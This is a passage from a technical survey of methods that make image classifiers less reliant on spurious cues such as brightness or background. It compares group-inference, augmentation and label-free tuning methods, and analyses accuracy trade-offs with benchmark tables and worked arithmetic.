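The Waterbirds scores also benefit from the balance of the validation set, to which both methods fit their corrections without using its bias labels. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water in that set, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The background therefore doesn't predict the class, and even an ordinary new last layer fitted to these images would be less likely to rely on it. CelebA is a harder test because only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation set are men.

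The choice of encoders could matter for a brightness cue. Several of CHORD's encoders, like the features behind the biased committee, were learned from images with randomly changed colours and brightness, so they may separate bright dogs from dark ones less well than they separate backgrounds. Li and colleagues don't test this.

### Concepts, shared shortcuts and self-distillation

Zhao and colleagues' method, D2CP, uses a generative model to look for the cue. They train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, together with an encoder that breaks each image into a list of concepts. A simple classifier then learns the classes from these concepts. Using the images this classifier is most confident about, D2CP finds the concepts that contribute most to both classes and uses them to give every image a bias label. A pretrained vision transformer then learns the class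 using group DRO with these labels, while a projection removes the directions that predict the cue.

Unlike NSF and CHORD, D2CP has been tested directly on colour. Zhao and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST with two classes (digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9) and two colours (red and green), in which about 1% of the training images were conflicting. Worst-group accuracy was 9.4% with standard training and 92.0% with D2CP. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the concepts, because D2CP also uses a second set of groups guessed by an older method, XRM, and those groups alone reached 91.0%. The two conflicting test groups have only 46 and 48 images, so one image changes a group's accuracy by about two points.

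On CelebA, Zhao and colleagues checked the guessed labels against the recorded gender. The labels were right for 98.7% of blond women but only 50.3% of blond men, the rarest group. They are still useful, because men make up a much larger share of the group labelled as blond men than of blond people overall. Based on the group sizes, that group would contain about 698 men and 297 women, so 70% of it would be men, compared with fewer than 6% of all blond people in the training set.

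ShortcutProbe, from 2025, searches a trained network's features for shortcuts that lead to the same prediction for images of different classes. For example, if the network classifies both bright dogs and bright cats as dogs, brightness is a likely shortcut. The method then retrains the network so that its predictions no longer depend on these shortcuts. Like methods that use a list of the network's errors, it needs images that the network misclassifies.

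Debiasify, also from 2025, uses self-distillation, training a network's shallow layers to imitate its deep ones. It assumes that shallow layers hold simple attributes and that deeper layers hold more complex features that predict the class better. DeNetDM relies on nearly the opposite pattern, since its deep branch kept the colour and its shallow branch learned the digit. The two designs are too different for one to refute the other, but together they suggest that we can't tell from depth alone where a network stores a cue.

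### What a dark dog made from a pale one must keep

A method that finds the 250 dark dogs in the running example adds no new images, and the network can memorise those 250. Darkening the 4,750 bright dogs, which include many more breeds and poses, would give the network 4,750 more images of dark dogs.

Take the pale dog on the lawn, whose fur has a grey value of 194, and the dark cat, whose fur has a value of 48. Multiplying the dog's fur by 0.25 makes it about as dark as the cat's. The new image is useful only if everything that identifies the dog remains:

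- The muzzle, ears and outline must stay those of a dog. If the program copies the cat's ears along with its dark fur, the label "dog" becomes wrong, or at least misleading.
- Details must remain visible. A nose with a grey value of 30 stands out clearly against fur of 194 but hardly at all against fur of 48.
- The lawn should stay as it is, because a dog in an evenly darkened picture is still lighter than its background.
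- The edit shouldn't leave traces that go with a class. If only dogs have artificially darkened fur, its flat texture becomes a new cue for "dog". Lightening dark cats in the same way reduces this risk.

For brightness, a program can make this change directly if it has an outline of the animal. The methods below are for developers who don't know the cue or can't edit it this easily.

### Swapping features and blending images

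In 2021, Lee, Kim and colleagues proposed *disentangled feature augmentation*, which swaps features between images rather than editing pixels. Two encoders process each image, one meant to capture the core features and the other the cue. To encourage this division, a biased classifier trained with generalised cross-entropy supplies example weights, much as in LfF. After some training, the method starts swapping cue features between images in a batch. For example, it combines the core features of a bright dog with the cue features of a dark cat to represent a dark dog, which the main classifier is trained to label "dog".

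This avoids having to draw a convincing dark nose, but it depends on separating the core features cleanly from the cue features. If the cue features also describe the ears, the combined features partly describe a cat. If the core features still contain brightness, the classifier can keep using it. The program should therefore start swapping only after the encoders have begun to specialise.

Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, blend whole images. They first train a network and record after every epoch which images it classifies correctly. Every five epochs, they lower the loss weights of images it often gets wrong, so that these become even harder to learn. At the end, images that it has never got right count as conflicting and the rest as aligned. Each new image x then combines an aligned one with a conflicting one, and its label y combines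 theirs:

```
x = λ · x_aligned + (1 − λ) · x_conflicting
y = λ · y_aligned + (1 − λ) · y_conflicting
```

In the running example, blending a bright dog with a bright cat gives a bright picture whose label is part dog and part cat, so brightness no longer determines the label. Blending a bright dog with a dark dog gives a dog of intermediate brightness. A small network sets the distribution from which the program draws λ. Gradient reversal trains this network to make blends that are difficult for the classifier, while the classifier learns to get them right.

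The table gives accuracy on the whole test set of Corrupted CIFAR-10 for different shares of aligned training images.

| What the network learns from | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blends | 58.8% | 46.1% | 40.0% | 33.6% |
| Two presumed aligned images | 35.2% | 34.0% | 32.9% | 32.0% |
| Two presumed conflicting images | 60.2% | 54.1% | 48.4% | 40.4% |
| One of each, fixed distribution for λ | 63.8% | 56.4% | 50.9% | 43.1% |
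| One of each, learned distribution for λ | 64.7% | 57.4% | 50.8% | 43.9% |

Which images are blended matters far more than how the program chooses λ. Blending one image of each kind adds 5 to 11 points to training without blends, and learning the distribution of λ adds at most another point. Morerio and colleagues report much larger gains over standard training (45.2% in the first column), but they took the standard training scores from Nam and colleagues, while their own networks started from ImageNet features. The row without blends is therefore a better baseline.

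Guessing the split lowers accuracy only a little when the bias is weaker, but more when it is stronger. With the true split, accuracy would be 66.3% when 95% of images are aligned and 49.0% when 99.5% are. With a random split, it would be 50.3% and 21.5%. BiaSwap, which transfers the cue between pictures with an image-translation network, scored 47.0% and 35.9% in the paper's comparison, so more realistic edits don't guarantee better results.

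### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model can generate the rare combinations from scratch. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* captions the images with the highest loss under a biased classifier, then uses a pretrained model to generate more images from those captions. If a black dog is captioned "a dog on a sofa" instead of "a black dog on a sofa", the caption omits the attribute that matters and the generated dog could be pale.

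*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) instead generates more of the common combinations. It trains a diffusion model on the biased data and uses the resulting bias-aligned pictures, such as bright dogs and dark cats, to train the biased model. A biased model trained on the real photographs can gradually memorise the 250 dark dogs, and then their loss no longer stands out. A model trained only on synthetic pictures can't have memorised them, so the dark dogs should have a high loss when it processes the real training set. A reweighting or grouping method can then use that loss. The synthetic pictures don't need to be convincing examples of their classes, because the final classifier learns from the real ones.

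### Inferring groups compared with making examples

| | Inferring groups | Making examples |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The cue separates images in some network's features | The cue can change while the core feature stays the same |
| Computing cost | From seconds after standard training (NSF, CHORD) to a full second training run (U-EnD) or a diffusion model (D2CP) | From a second encoder or an extra network for blending to training a diffusion model and generating thousands of images |
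| Typical failure | The groups follow the class, the pose or the difficulty of the image instead of the cue | The new images have wrong labels, lose details or contain a new cue |

CHORD took 4.5 seconds on Waterbirds and 13.9 seconds on CelebA with a single graphics card. These times exclude training the original network and computing the features of all the encoders, but a developer has to do this only once and can then try many settings quickly. U-EnD requires training another network for every new EnD setting.

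Some of these failures are also easier to notice than others. A developer can look at generated pictures and see a dog with a cat's ears, but can't inspect swapped features as directly. Wrongly guessed groups can also be hard to spot, because a cluster of 500 photographs may have several things in common. If brightness is the suspected cue, the developer can run the same brightness check on guessed groups as on heavily weighted images.

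Most methods that make new examples need some conflicting images to learn what to swap or blend. TB1 has none, since all its dogs are bright and all its cats are dark. A developer who already suspects brightness can still make new examples by darkening the dog images directly.

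## Choosing settings when no bias labels exist

Most of the methods so far have settings that developers must choose, such as the learning rate, the stopping time and the weight on misclassified images. They usually train with several combinations and keep the one that scores best on held-out validation images. Many methods described as label-free train without bias labels but use them to compute this score.

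### Bias labels in the validation set

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured how much JTT depends on such labels. They chose its settings once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires bias labels, and once by average accuracy, which doesn't. They did the same for LfF and for CVaR DRO, which concentrates training on the images that currently have the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

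| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without bias labels for choosing settings, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and about 40 on CelebA. It then does worse than standard training, which reached 72.6% and 47.2% when its settings were chosen by that measure. Choosing JTT's settings by average accuracy typically led to a weaker L2 penalty and longer training, and both reduce the effect of giving some examples extra weight.

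The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, about the same as with the full set, but only 76.0% with half as many. The half-size set has about seven waterbirds on each background, so a single image changes the accuracy of either group by about 14 points. On CelebA, 993 images were enough.

Barbano and colleagues state that U-EnD needs an unbiased validation set, which they use to fit the clusters and to choose the strengths of EnD's two terms.

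Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that using bias labels for tuning defeats the purpose of inferring groups. A developer with a small labelled set could use it to retrain the last layer, as DFR does. A method that needs labels for tuning should therefore be compared with DFR, not standard training. A program can compute labels for brightness, so the problem mainly concerns cues that nobody suspects.

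### Why ordinary validation accuracy picks the biased classifier

In the running example, an ordinary validation set is 95% aligned, like the training set. Suppose one choice of settings produces the earlier classifier that relies partly on brightness (Classifier 1) and another produces one that relies on it less (Classifier 2):

| | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Validation accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
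|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 99% | 60% | 97.1% | 79.5% |
| Classifier 2 | 95% | 90% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

The first classifier has higher validation accuracy, although the second is 13 points better on balanced data. The validation set has 19 aligned images for every conflicting one, so a one-point loss on aligned images cancels out a 19-point gain on conflicting ones. The second classifier loses four points on aligned images and would have to gain 76 on conflicting ones to match the first, but it could gain at most 40.

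The same problem affects early stopping. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) tracked a network's accuracy as it trained on Waterbirds. For part of the training, accuracy on conflicting validation images rose while accuracy on aligned images fell, which temporarily lowered the average. Stopping when average accuracy falls could therefore end training just as the network is becoming less biased.

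They call the resulting loss the *price of unawareness*:

```
price = best worst-group accuracy among all settings tried
        / worst-group accuracy of the setting with the best validation accuracy
```

A ratio of 1 means that choosing settings without bias labels does not worsen the result. On Waterbirds, weighted to match the training mix, the ratio was 1.36 for JTT, 1.32 for LfF and 1.03 for standard training. The JTT model with the best validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, slightly below the 44.9% of standard training. The ratio's numerator comes from the test results, so even a developer with a bias-labelled validation set might not reach it.

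### TAB: no extra settings to choose

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), avoids the choice by having no settings beyond those of standard training:

1. Train a network in the standard way and record the loss on every training image after each pass.
2. Within each class, split the images into two clusters by their whole loss histories, using k-means.
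3. Repeat randomly chosen images from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged set.

Using the loss history avoids having to choose JTT's stopping time. Once a network has memorised a dark dog, that image's loss is as low as any other's, but the history still shows that the loss fell late. The clusters don't have to separate dark dogs perfectly. For example, if 100 of the 250 images in the smaller dog cluster are dark, repeating all 250 until there are 4,750 raises the share of dark dogs in the class from 5% to about 22%.

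The next table gives worst-group accuracy with all settings chosen by ordinary validation accuracy. The first two columns are for coloured digits with bias strengths of 99% and 98%. Only group DRO uses bias labels in training.

| Method | Odd or even digit | Ten digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.0% | 47.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| LfF | 3.0% | 48.5% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
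| JTT | 79.3% | 57.2% | 44.5% | 37.8% |
| TAB | 81.9% | 63.3% | 55.9% | 40.0% |
| Group DRO | 57.7% | 59.3% | 68.5% | 85.7% |

TAB is the best label-free method in three columns and ties with LfF in the fourth, but on CelebA it gains only five points over standard training. The repetition raised the share of conflicting images in the CelebA training set from 0.8% to 9.4%, compared with a rise from 5% to 66% on Waterbirds. TAB seems fairly safe when there may be no bias. On a dataset of 200 bird species with no known cue, its average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for standard training.

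The network still needs a learning rate and an L2 penalty, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took these from the standard network with the best validation accuracy. A TAB run took up to 2.5 times as long as standard training, but JTT, including the search for its settings, took almost 15 times as long as TAB.

### XRM: mistakes on images a network hasn't seen

Pezeshki and colleagues keep the settings but choose them by a score that needs no bias labels. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), trains two networks, each on a random half of the training images:

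1. Each network predicts the classes of the images in the other network's half.
2. If it confidently disagrees with an image's label, the program may change that label to the predicted class.
3. Both networks continue training on their own halves with the changed labels.
4. The developer repeats this with different settings and keeps the pair of networks with the most changed labels at the end.
5. An image counts as conflicting if at least one of the two final networks gets its original class wrong.

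With n classes and a probability p for the predicted class, the chance of a change is

```
(p − 1/n) · n / (n − 1)
```

With two classes, a label changes with probability 2p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives its predicted class. If a network has never seen a particular dark dog and gives "cat" a probability of 95%, the label changes to "cat" with a probability of 90%. If it changes, the other network learns from a dark animal labelled "cat", which strengthens its reliance on brightness. At the start of training p is close to ½, so almost no labels change.

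The fifth step also works for validation images, so the developer can choose settings for the final classifier by their worst-group accuracy on the inferred groups. The table gives the true worst-group accuracy of group DRO with three sources of groups.

| Data | Classes only | Human labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
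| Average of seven data sets | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

XRM's higher average comes entirely from ColorMNIST. Without it, the averages are 80.1% for human labels and 79.5% for XRM, a small gap for a method that uses no bias labels. The results also depend on the final training method. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut the groups to equal size instead of using group DRO, accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with human labels.

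Counting changed labels is a good guide only if the cue causes most of the confident mistakes. In the running example, an ideal pair of biased networks would change about 500 labels. A pair that had learned badly might change more, and the rule would then select it.

### EVaLS: a worst score over inferred environments

Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS) starts from a finished network and retrains only its last layer. An *environment* here is a subset of the data in which the link between cue and class has a different strength than in the rest. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, proceed as follows:

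1. Divide the held-out images at random into a retraining part and a selection part.
2. In each class of the retraining part, take the k images with the highest loss and the k with the lowest, and fit a new last layer to them.
3. Divide the selection part into two environments with an older method, EIIL, which looks for a split that makes the relation between the network's predictions and the classes as different as possible.
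4. Split each environment by class and compute the accuracy in every part.
5. Repeat the second step with other values of k, and keep the layer whose lowest accuracy is highest.

Because conflicting images tend to have a high loss, some mixture of high-loss and low-loss images should be balanced between conflicting and aligned images. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that such a mixture exists if the network's scores follow a normal distribution in each group and vary more among conflicting images than among aligned ones. If the scores vary less among conflicting images, the proof also requires the groups' average scores to be far enough apart. The proof doesn't give the right proportions, so the method needs the selection part.

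The inferred environments are far from pure. On data with spurious cues, the share of conflicting images within a class differed by 28.7 percentage points on average between the two. If dark dogs made up 40% of the dogs in one environment, for example, they might make up 11% in the other. This was enough to choose k, as worst-group accuracy shows:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
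| Standard training | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| EVaLS | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| EVaLS, with bias labels for selection | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |

Real labels improve on the inferred environments by at most 1.4 points, and they can do harm when they record the wrong cue. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images in which both a colour and the style of an added picture correlated with the class, and they gave the methods labels for style only. EVaLS did better with its inferred environments than with those labels, because choosing settings by the style labels ignores errors due to colour.

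EVaLS needs a reasonably large held-out set because it retrains on only part of that set. It also depends on the network having learned the cue. On two text datasets whose groups differ mainly in size, the environments for some classes differed by only one or two points, so Ghaznavi and colleagues don't recommend the method for such data.

### uLA: groups from a pretrained network

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, get their substitute for bias labels from a network that has learned from the training images without class labels. Their method, uLA, has four steps:

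1. Train this network, freeze it and fit a linear classifier for the class to its features. Treat the classifier's predictions as guesses of the cue.
2. Count how often each class occurs with each prediction.
3. Train the final network, starting from the pretrained one. During training, add the logarithm of the class's share among images with the same prediction to the network's score for that class.
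4. Choose the settings and stopping time with a score based on the same predictions, and use the final network without the added term.

If the linear classifier gives every bright animal a 95% probability of being a dog, the added term for a bright picture is ln 0.95 = −0.05 for "dog" and ln 0.05 = −3.0 for "cat". The final network can then classify a bright cat correctly in training only if its own score for "cat" is at least 2.9 higher than its score for "dog", so it has to learn more than brightness. BAdd is similar but uses a known cue.

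The fourth step is possible because the first network stays fixed. In LfF, the biased network changes throughout training, so it provides no stable standard for comparing settings. Tsirigotis and colleagues choose the settings for pretraining by ordinary validation accuracy. This should do little harm, because the method needs a biased first network.

In the uLA paper's experiments, uLA matched or beat methods that use bias labels for validation. It was also the only method in the comparison that consistently improved on standard training when some combinations of class and bias attribute were missing from the training data. That test involved recognising the shape of an object held by a robot arm, after training on images that showed each shape in only some of the colours. Reweighting can't help with a missing combination because there are no images to weight.

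### Learning the settings from a few labels

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, September 2026) replaces the search over settings with a single training run. One of its two methods, Bi-PG-DRO, works on two levels at once. The lower level fits the last layer to the training images with a form of group DRO, using guessed groups. To reduce the worst group's loss on labelled validation images, the upper level adjusts the features, the group guesses and a setting η, which limits how unequal the group weights can become.

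The method therefore still needs bias labels for some of the validation examples, namely 5% on the paper's version of Colored MNIST, 15% on CelebA and 3% on a collection of online comments. In CelebA's usual validation set, 15% is about 3,000 images, of which only about 27 show blond men. The second method, Bi-HDRO, also needs bias labels for all training images.

In the Bi-PG-DRO tests, the rarest group also looks different at test time, with blond men, for instance, wearing glasses in the test images but not in training. Bi-PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.7% on CelebA, compared with 66.7% for an older method that also guesses groups from a few labels and 51.4% for XRM. On the coloured digits it scored 71.7%, and the best alternative scored 70.0% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

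### What the images and classes can't settle

All these substitutes need some evidence of which property is the spurious cue. If the training and validation sets both contain only bright dogs and dark cats, as in TB1, a brightness rule and a shape rule fit the data equally well. A network that relies on brightness makes no mistakes because of it, so XRM changes no labels for that reason, and the images with the highest losses in EVaLS are difficult for other reasons. As in the tests with equally predictive cues, the network's inductive bias then determines which rule it learns.

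The wrong rule can also score higher on the available data. Arjovsky and colleagues' 2019 version of Colored MNIST has two classes, two colours and deliberately noisy labels. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of the training images. The colour agrees with it in 80% of one subset and 90% of another, or 85% overall. Where shape and colour disagree, colour is right more often, so the best rule that uses both scores 85%, the same as colour alone. Adding more validation data with the same mix would not make shape score higher than colour.

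Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that the problem goes deeper than accuracy. They compare these data with a second data set, MCOLOR, in which colour determines the label with 15% noise and shape is the cue:

| | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the core feature: shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is the core feature: colour agrees with the label | 80% | 90% | 85% |
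| Colour is the core feature: shape agrees with the label | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is the core feature: colour agrees with the label | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Once the subsets are mixed, each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in both cases. A method that uses only images and labels can't distinguish the cases, so it must fail on at least one. If the subsets are known, a method can identify the core feature as the one whose agreement with the label stays constant across subsets.

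Lin and colleagues prove that whenever a cue is correlated with the class, a different choice of core features and cues could have produced exactly the same distribution of images and labels. Collecting more images of the same kind therefore doesn't help. They also tested the two cases, using a cue that agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images. They gave the subsets to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every subset.

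| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which guesses the subsets | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the true subsets | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the property a standard network relies on is the spurious cue. This is true in the first case, so EIIL succeeds. In the second case colour is a legitimate feature, and EIIL trains the network not to use it. XRM makes the same assumption, so its 69.7% on ColorMNIST doesn't contradict the theorem, and it would probably fail in the second case too.

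What can settle the question is extra information about each image, such as when or where someone took it. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses this information to divide the data into environments. They give two conditions under which it finds the core features, where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the class Y that remains once X is known, Z is the extra information and ρ(Z) is a division based on it:

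```
for every division:            H(Y | core, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core)
for each cue, some division:   H(Y | cue) − H(Y | cue, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0
```

The first condition means that Z must add no information about the class once the core features are known. The second means that the link between each cue and the class must vary with Z. Suppose the pet photographs come from two websites, and brightness indicates the class 95% of the time on one and 80% on the other. If shape is equally informative on both, the website meets both conditions. If brightness indicated the class 95% of the time on both, the second condition would fail. Folders sorted by species would violate the first condition.

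Lin and colleagues show that both conditions are also necessary for ZIN, given some further assumptions. A division that can depend freely on each image and its label violates the first condition, so a network's errors can't simply replace Z. The guarantee covers selecting separate features and linear combinations of them, not deep networks in general.

ZIN performed better with more recorded attributes. In a test on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as a hidden cue. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6% with one attribute other than gender, such as age or glasses, and 67.3% with seven. Standard training also scored 47.6%, and IRM with the recorded gender scored 75.0%.

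Ghaznavi and colleagues say EVaLS is consistent with this result because the method claims only to make a trained network less reliant on the shortcuts it has learned, not to identify spurious attributes. That is a reasonable defence, but the developer must still decide whether a property the network relies on is a shortcut. If a network for skin conditions relied on redness, its high-loss images might be mostly inflamed skin that doesn't look red, and EVaLS could reduce the network's use of a real symptom.

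## What debiasing costs and gains in accuracy

When a classifier trained mostly on bright dogs and dark cats stops relying on brightness, it usually does better on dark dogs and bright cats but worse on bright dogs and dark cats. Whether its overall accuracy rises or falls depends on the share of each group in the test set.

### The mix at which two classifiers tie

With s for the share of aligned test images, the earlier formula for accuracy reads

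```
A(s) = s × A_aligned + (1 − s) × A_conflicting
```

Suppose debiasing gains G points on conflicting images and loses L points on aligned ones. The standard and the debiased classifier tie when s × L = (1 − s) × G, which gives

```
s* = G / (G + L)
```

The debiased classifier is more accurate than the standard one when the share of aligned images is below s*, and less accurate when it is above. In the earlier validation example, the standard classifier scored 99% on aligned images and 60% on conflicting ones, while the debiased classifier scored 95% and 90%. Debiasing therefore gained 30 points on conflicting images (G) and lost 4 on aligned ones (L), which puts s* at 88%.

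The formula assumes that only the mix changes, while the images of each kind stay the same. It also treats all conflicting images alike. The network in Lim and colleagues' pet experiment did far worse on bright cats than on dark dogs, so its accuracy on conflicting images would depend on the ratio of the two. In such a case, it is safer to multiply each group's accuracy by its expected share and add the results.

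### The break-even point for Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues report unbiased and bias-conflicting accuracy for LfF, which gives more weight to images that a biased network gets wrong. They don't list its accuracy on aligned images, but simple arithmetic recovers it. One tenth of an unbiased Colored MNIST test set is aligned, so

```
unbiased  = 0.1 × aligned + 0.9 × conflicting
aligned   = 10 × unbiased − 9 × conflicting

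standard training:  10 × 35.34 − 9 × 28.15 = 100.05
LfF:                10 × 63.39 − 9 × 63.49 =  62.49
```

These scores are for training sets in which 99.5% of the images are aligned. The first result is slightly above 100%, probably because the published averages are rounded. Compared with standard training, LfF gains 35.3 points on conflicting images and loses about 37.5 on aligned ones, so the two methods tie when about 49% of the test images are aligned. If 99.5% of the test images were aligned, as in training, standard training would score about 99.6% and LfF about 62.5%.

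The same calculation for the other bias strengths gives the following figures. The last three columns are all derived.

| Aligned training images | Aligned accuracy, standard and LfF | Aligned share at which they tie | Accuracy with the training mix, standard and LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% and 82.0% | 37% | 98.5% and 82.2% |
| 98% | 99.7% and 78.8% | 52% | 98.9% and 78.8% |
| 99% | 99.9% and 72.4% | 52% | 99.4% and 72.4% |
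| 99.5% | 100% and 62.5% | 49% | 99.6% and 62.5% |

Calculating aligned accuracy by subtraction magnifies any error in the published averages. If LfF's unbiased accuracy in the last row were one point higher and its conflicting accuracy the same, its aligned accuracy would be ten points higher and the tie would move from 49% to 56%. Both scores vary by about two points between runs, but they probably rise and fall together, which would reduce the uncertainty. The learning curves Nam and colleagues describe fit the general pattern, with the standard network easily reaching 100% on aligned images and LfF's network about equally accurate on aligned and conflicting images.

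The share of aligned images in the test set can also change which debiasing method is most accurate. When 99.5% of training images are aligned, group DRO has a derived accuracy of 83.1% on aligned images and a published accuracy of 57.1% on conflicting ones. LfF is more accurate on the unbiased test set, but group DRO would lead by 70% to 63% on a test set split equally between aligned and conflicting images. By these figures, LfF is the most accurate of the three methods when less than 24% of test images are aligned, group DRO is between 24% and 63%, and standard training is above 63%.

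### Three reasons for the loss

A network can lose accuracy on aligned images for three different reasons:

- It gives up a cue that still predicts the class in the test data.
- It loses core information along with the cue, as when greyscale conversion removes the redness of a rash.
- It has to learn the core feature from few examples, because most of the training images can be classified by the cue.

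The Colored MNIST scores give a rough estimate of the first cost. A network trained on unbiased data classifies 96.4% of an unbiased test set correctly, even though colour doesn't help it identify the digits. Giving up colour should therefore lower accuracy on aligned images by about 3.6 points. LfF loses 37.5 points, and most of the remaining 34 probably come from the third cost, since so few of the training images are conflicting. A debiased network that reached 96.4% on both kinds of image would beat standard training on any test set with fewer than 95% aligned images.

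An experiment with NSF in *Let Samples Speak* shows the second drawback. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7% after the correction. When the researchers fitted the transformation with randomly chosen images instead of NSF's two subsets, it fell to 90.6%. They conclude that moving features towards a biased average corrupts the features.

### Why removing a cue can hurt even without noise

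*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) isolates the third and least intuitive cost in a setting where the other two can't occur. The core features determine the answer exactly, so the cue adds no information, and removing it leaves them intact. But there are fewer training examples than features, so many models fit the training data perfectly.

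Their smallest example predicts a number y from two core features, z₁ and z₂:

```
y   = 2·z₁ + 2·z₂
cue =   z₁ + a·z₂

only training example:  z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, cue = 1, y = 2
```

The example contains no information about z₂. Khani and Liang use the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still fit the example, which gradient descent tends to find in such problems. The *core model*, which uses only z₁ and z₂, learns the weights [2, 0], with a sum of squares of 4. The *full model* can also use the cue, so it gives z₁ and the cue a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares to 2. Because the cue contains a·z₂, the full model acts as if its weights were [2, a].

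The correct weight for z₂ is 2, so the core model is off by 2 and the full model by |a − 2|. Removing the cue therefore raises the error if a is between 0 and 4. For a test example with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the right answer is 4 and the core model predicts 2. The full model predicts 4 if a is 2, but only 1 if a is −1. Using the cue amounts to guessing the effect of z₂, which never varied in training, so it can either lower or raise the error.

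It can also be good for one group and bad for another. In a second example, there are three core features, each with a true weight of 2, and the cue is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The full model now acts as [2, 2, −2], while the core model learns [2, 0, 0]. Removing the cue hurts on examples that differ mainly in z₂ and helps on those that differ mainly in z₃. (The paper's text has these two the wrong way round, but its numbers lead to this result.)

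The general theorem covers any linear problem of this kind. Let θ and β be the true weights of the core features for the answer and for the cue. Π keeps only the directions in which the training examples vary, and Σ describes how the test examples vary. Then removing the cue raises the error exactly when w and u have the same sign and |w| < 2|u|, where

```
w = (β·Πθ) / (1 + β·Πβ)          weight the full model gives the cue
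u = (β·Mθ) / (β·Mβ)              weight that would be best for the test data
M = (I − Π) Σ (I − Π)            test variation that training did not cover
```

Keeping the cue is better than removing it as long as its weight lies between zero and twice the ideal value. In the two-feature example, w is 1 and u is 2/a, which again gives the range from 0 to 4.

Removing the cue can reduce accuracy even when the cue and the answer depend on entirely separate core features, or when they are statistically independent in both the training and the test data. In both cases, Khani and Liang construct test sets on which removal helps and others on which it hurts. Balancing the data set therefore doesn't guarantee that removal is safe, because the result also depends on how the core features vary. The core model does have the lower error when each test example gets the cue value that is worst for the model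 being tested.

### Lipstick and earrings

Real networks aren't linear, so Khani and Liang also tested small neural networks on CelebA. The task was to tell whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the cue. They used only 1,000 labelled training photographs and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
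|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the cue lowers average accuracy by one point but raises accuracy on the smallest group by almost 26 points. When the groups are combined, accuracy falls by about 5 points on aligned images and rises by almost 8 on conflicting ones. By the break-even formula, the two models therefore tie when 60% of images are aligned. The test set is 68% aligned, so the full model is only slightly ahead on average.

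In this experiment, "removing" the earrings feature means only withholding its label. The full model receives the photograph and a label for earrings, while the core model receives only the photograph, in which any earrings are still visible. Training a network to ignore a visible feature could reduce accuracy more.

Khani and Liang got similar results with pairs of handwritten digits. The network had to name the left digit, and the right digit matched it in 90% of pairs. Withholding the right digit's label lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% but raised accuracy on pairs whose digits differed from 53.4% to 64.1%. The gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, which fits the theory, since more examples leave fewer directions that the training data doesn't cover.

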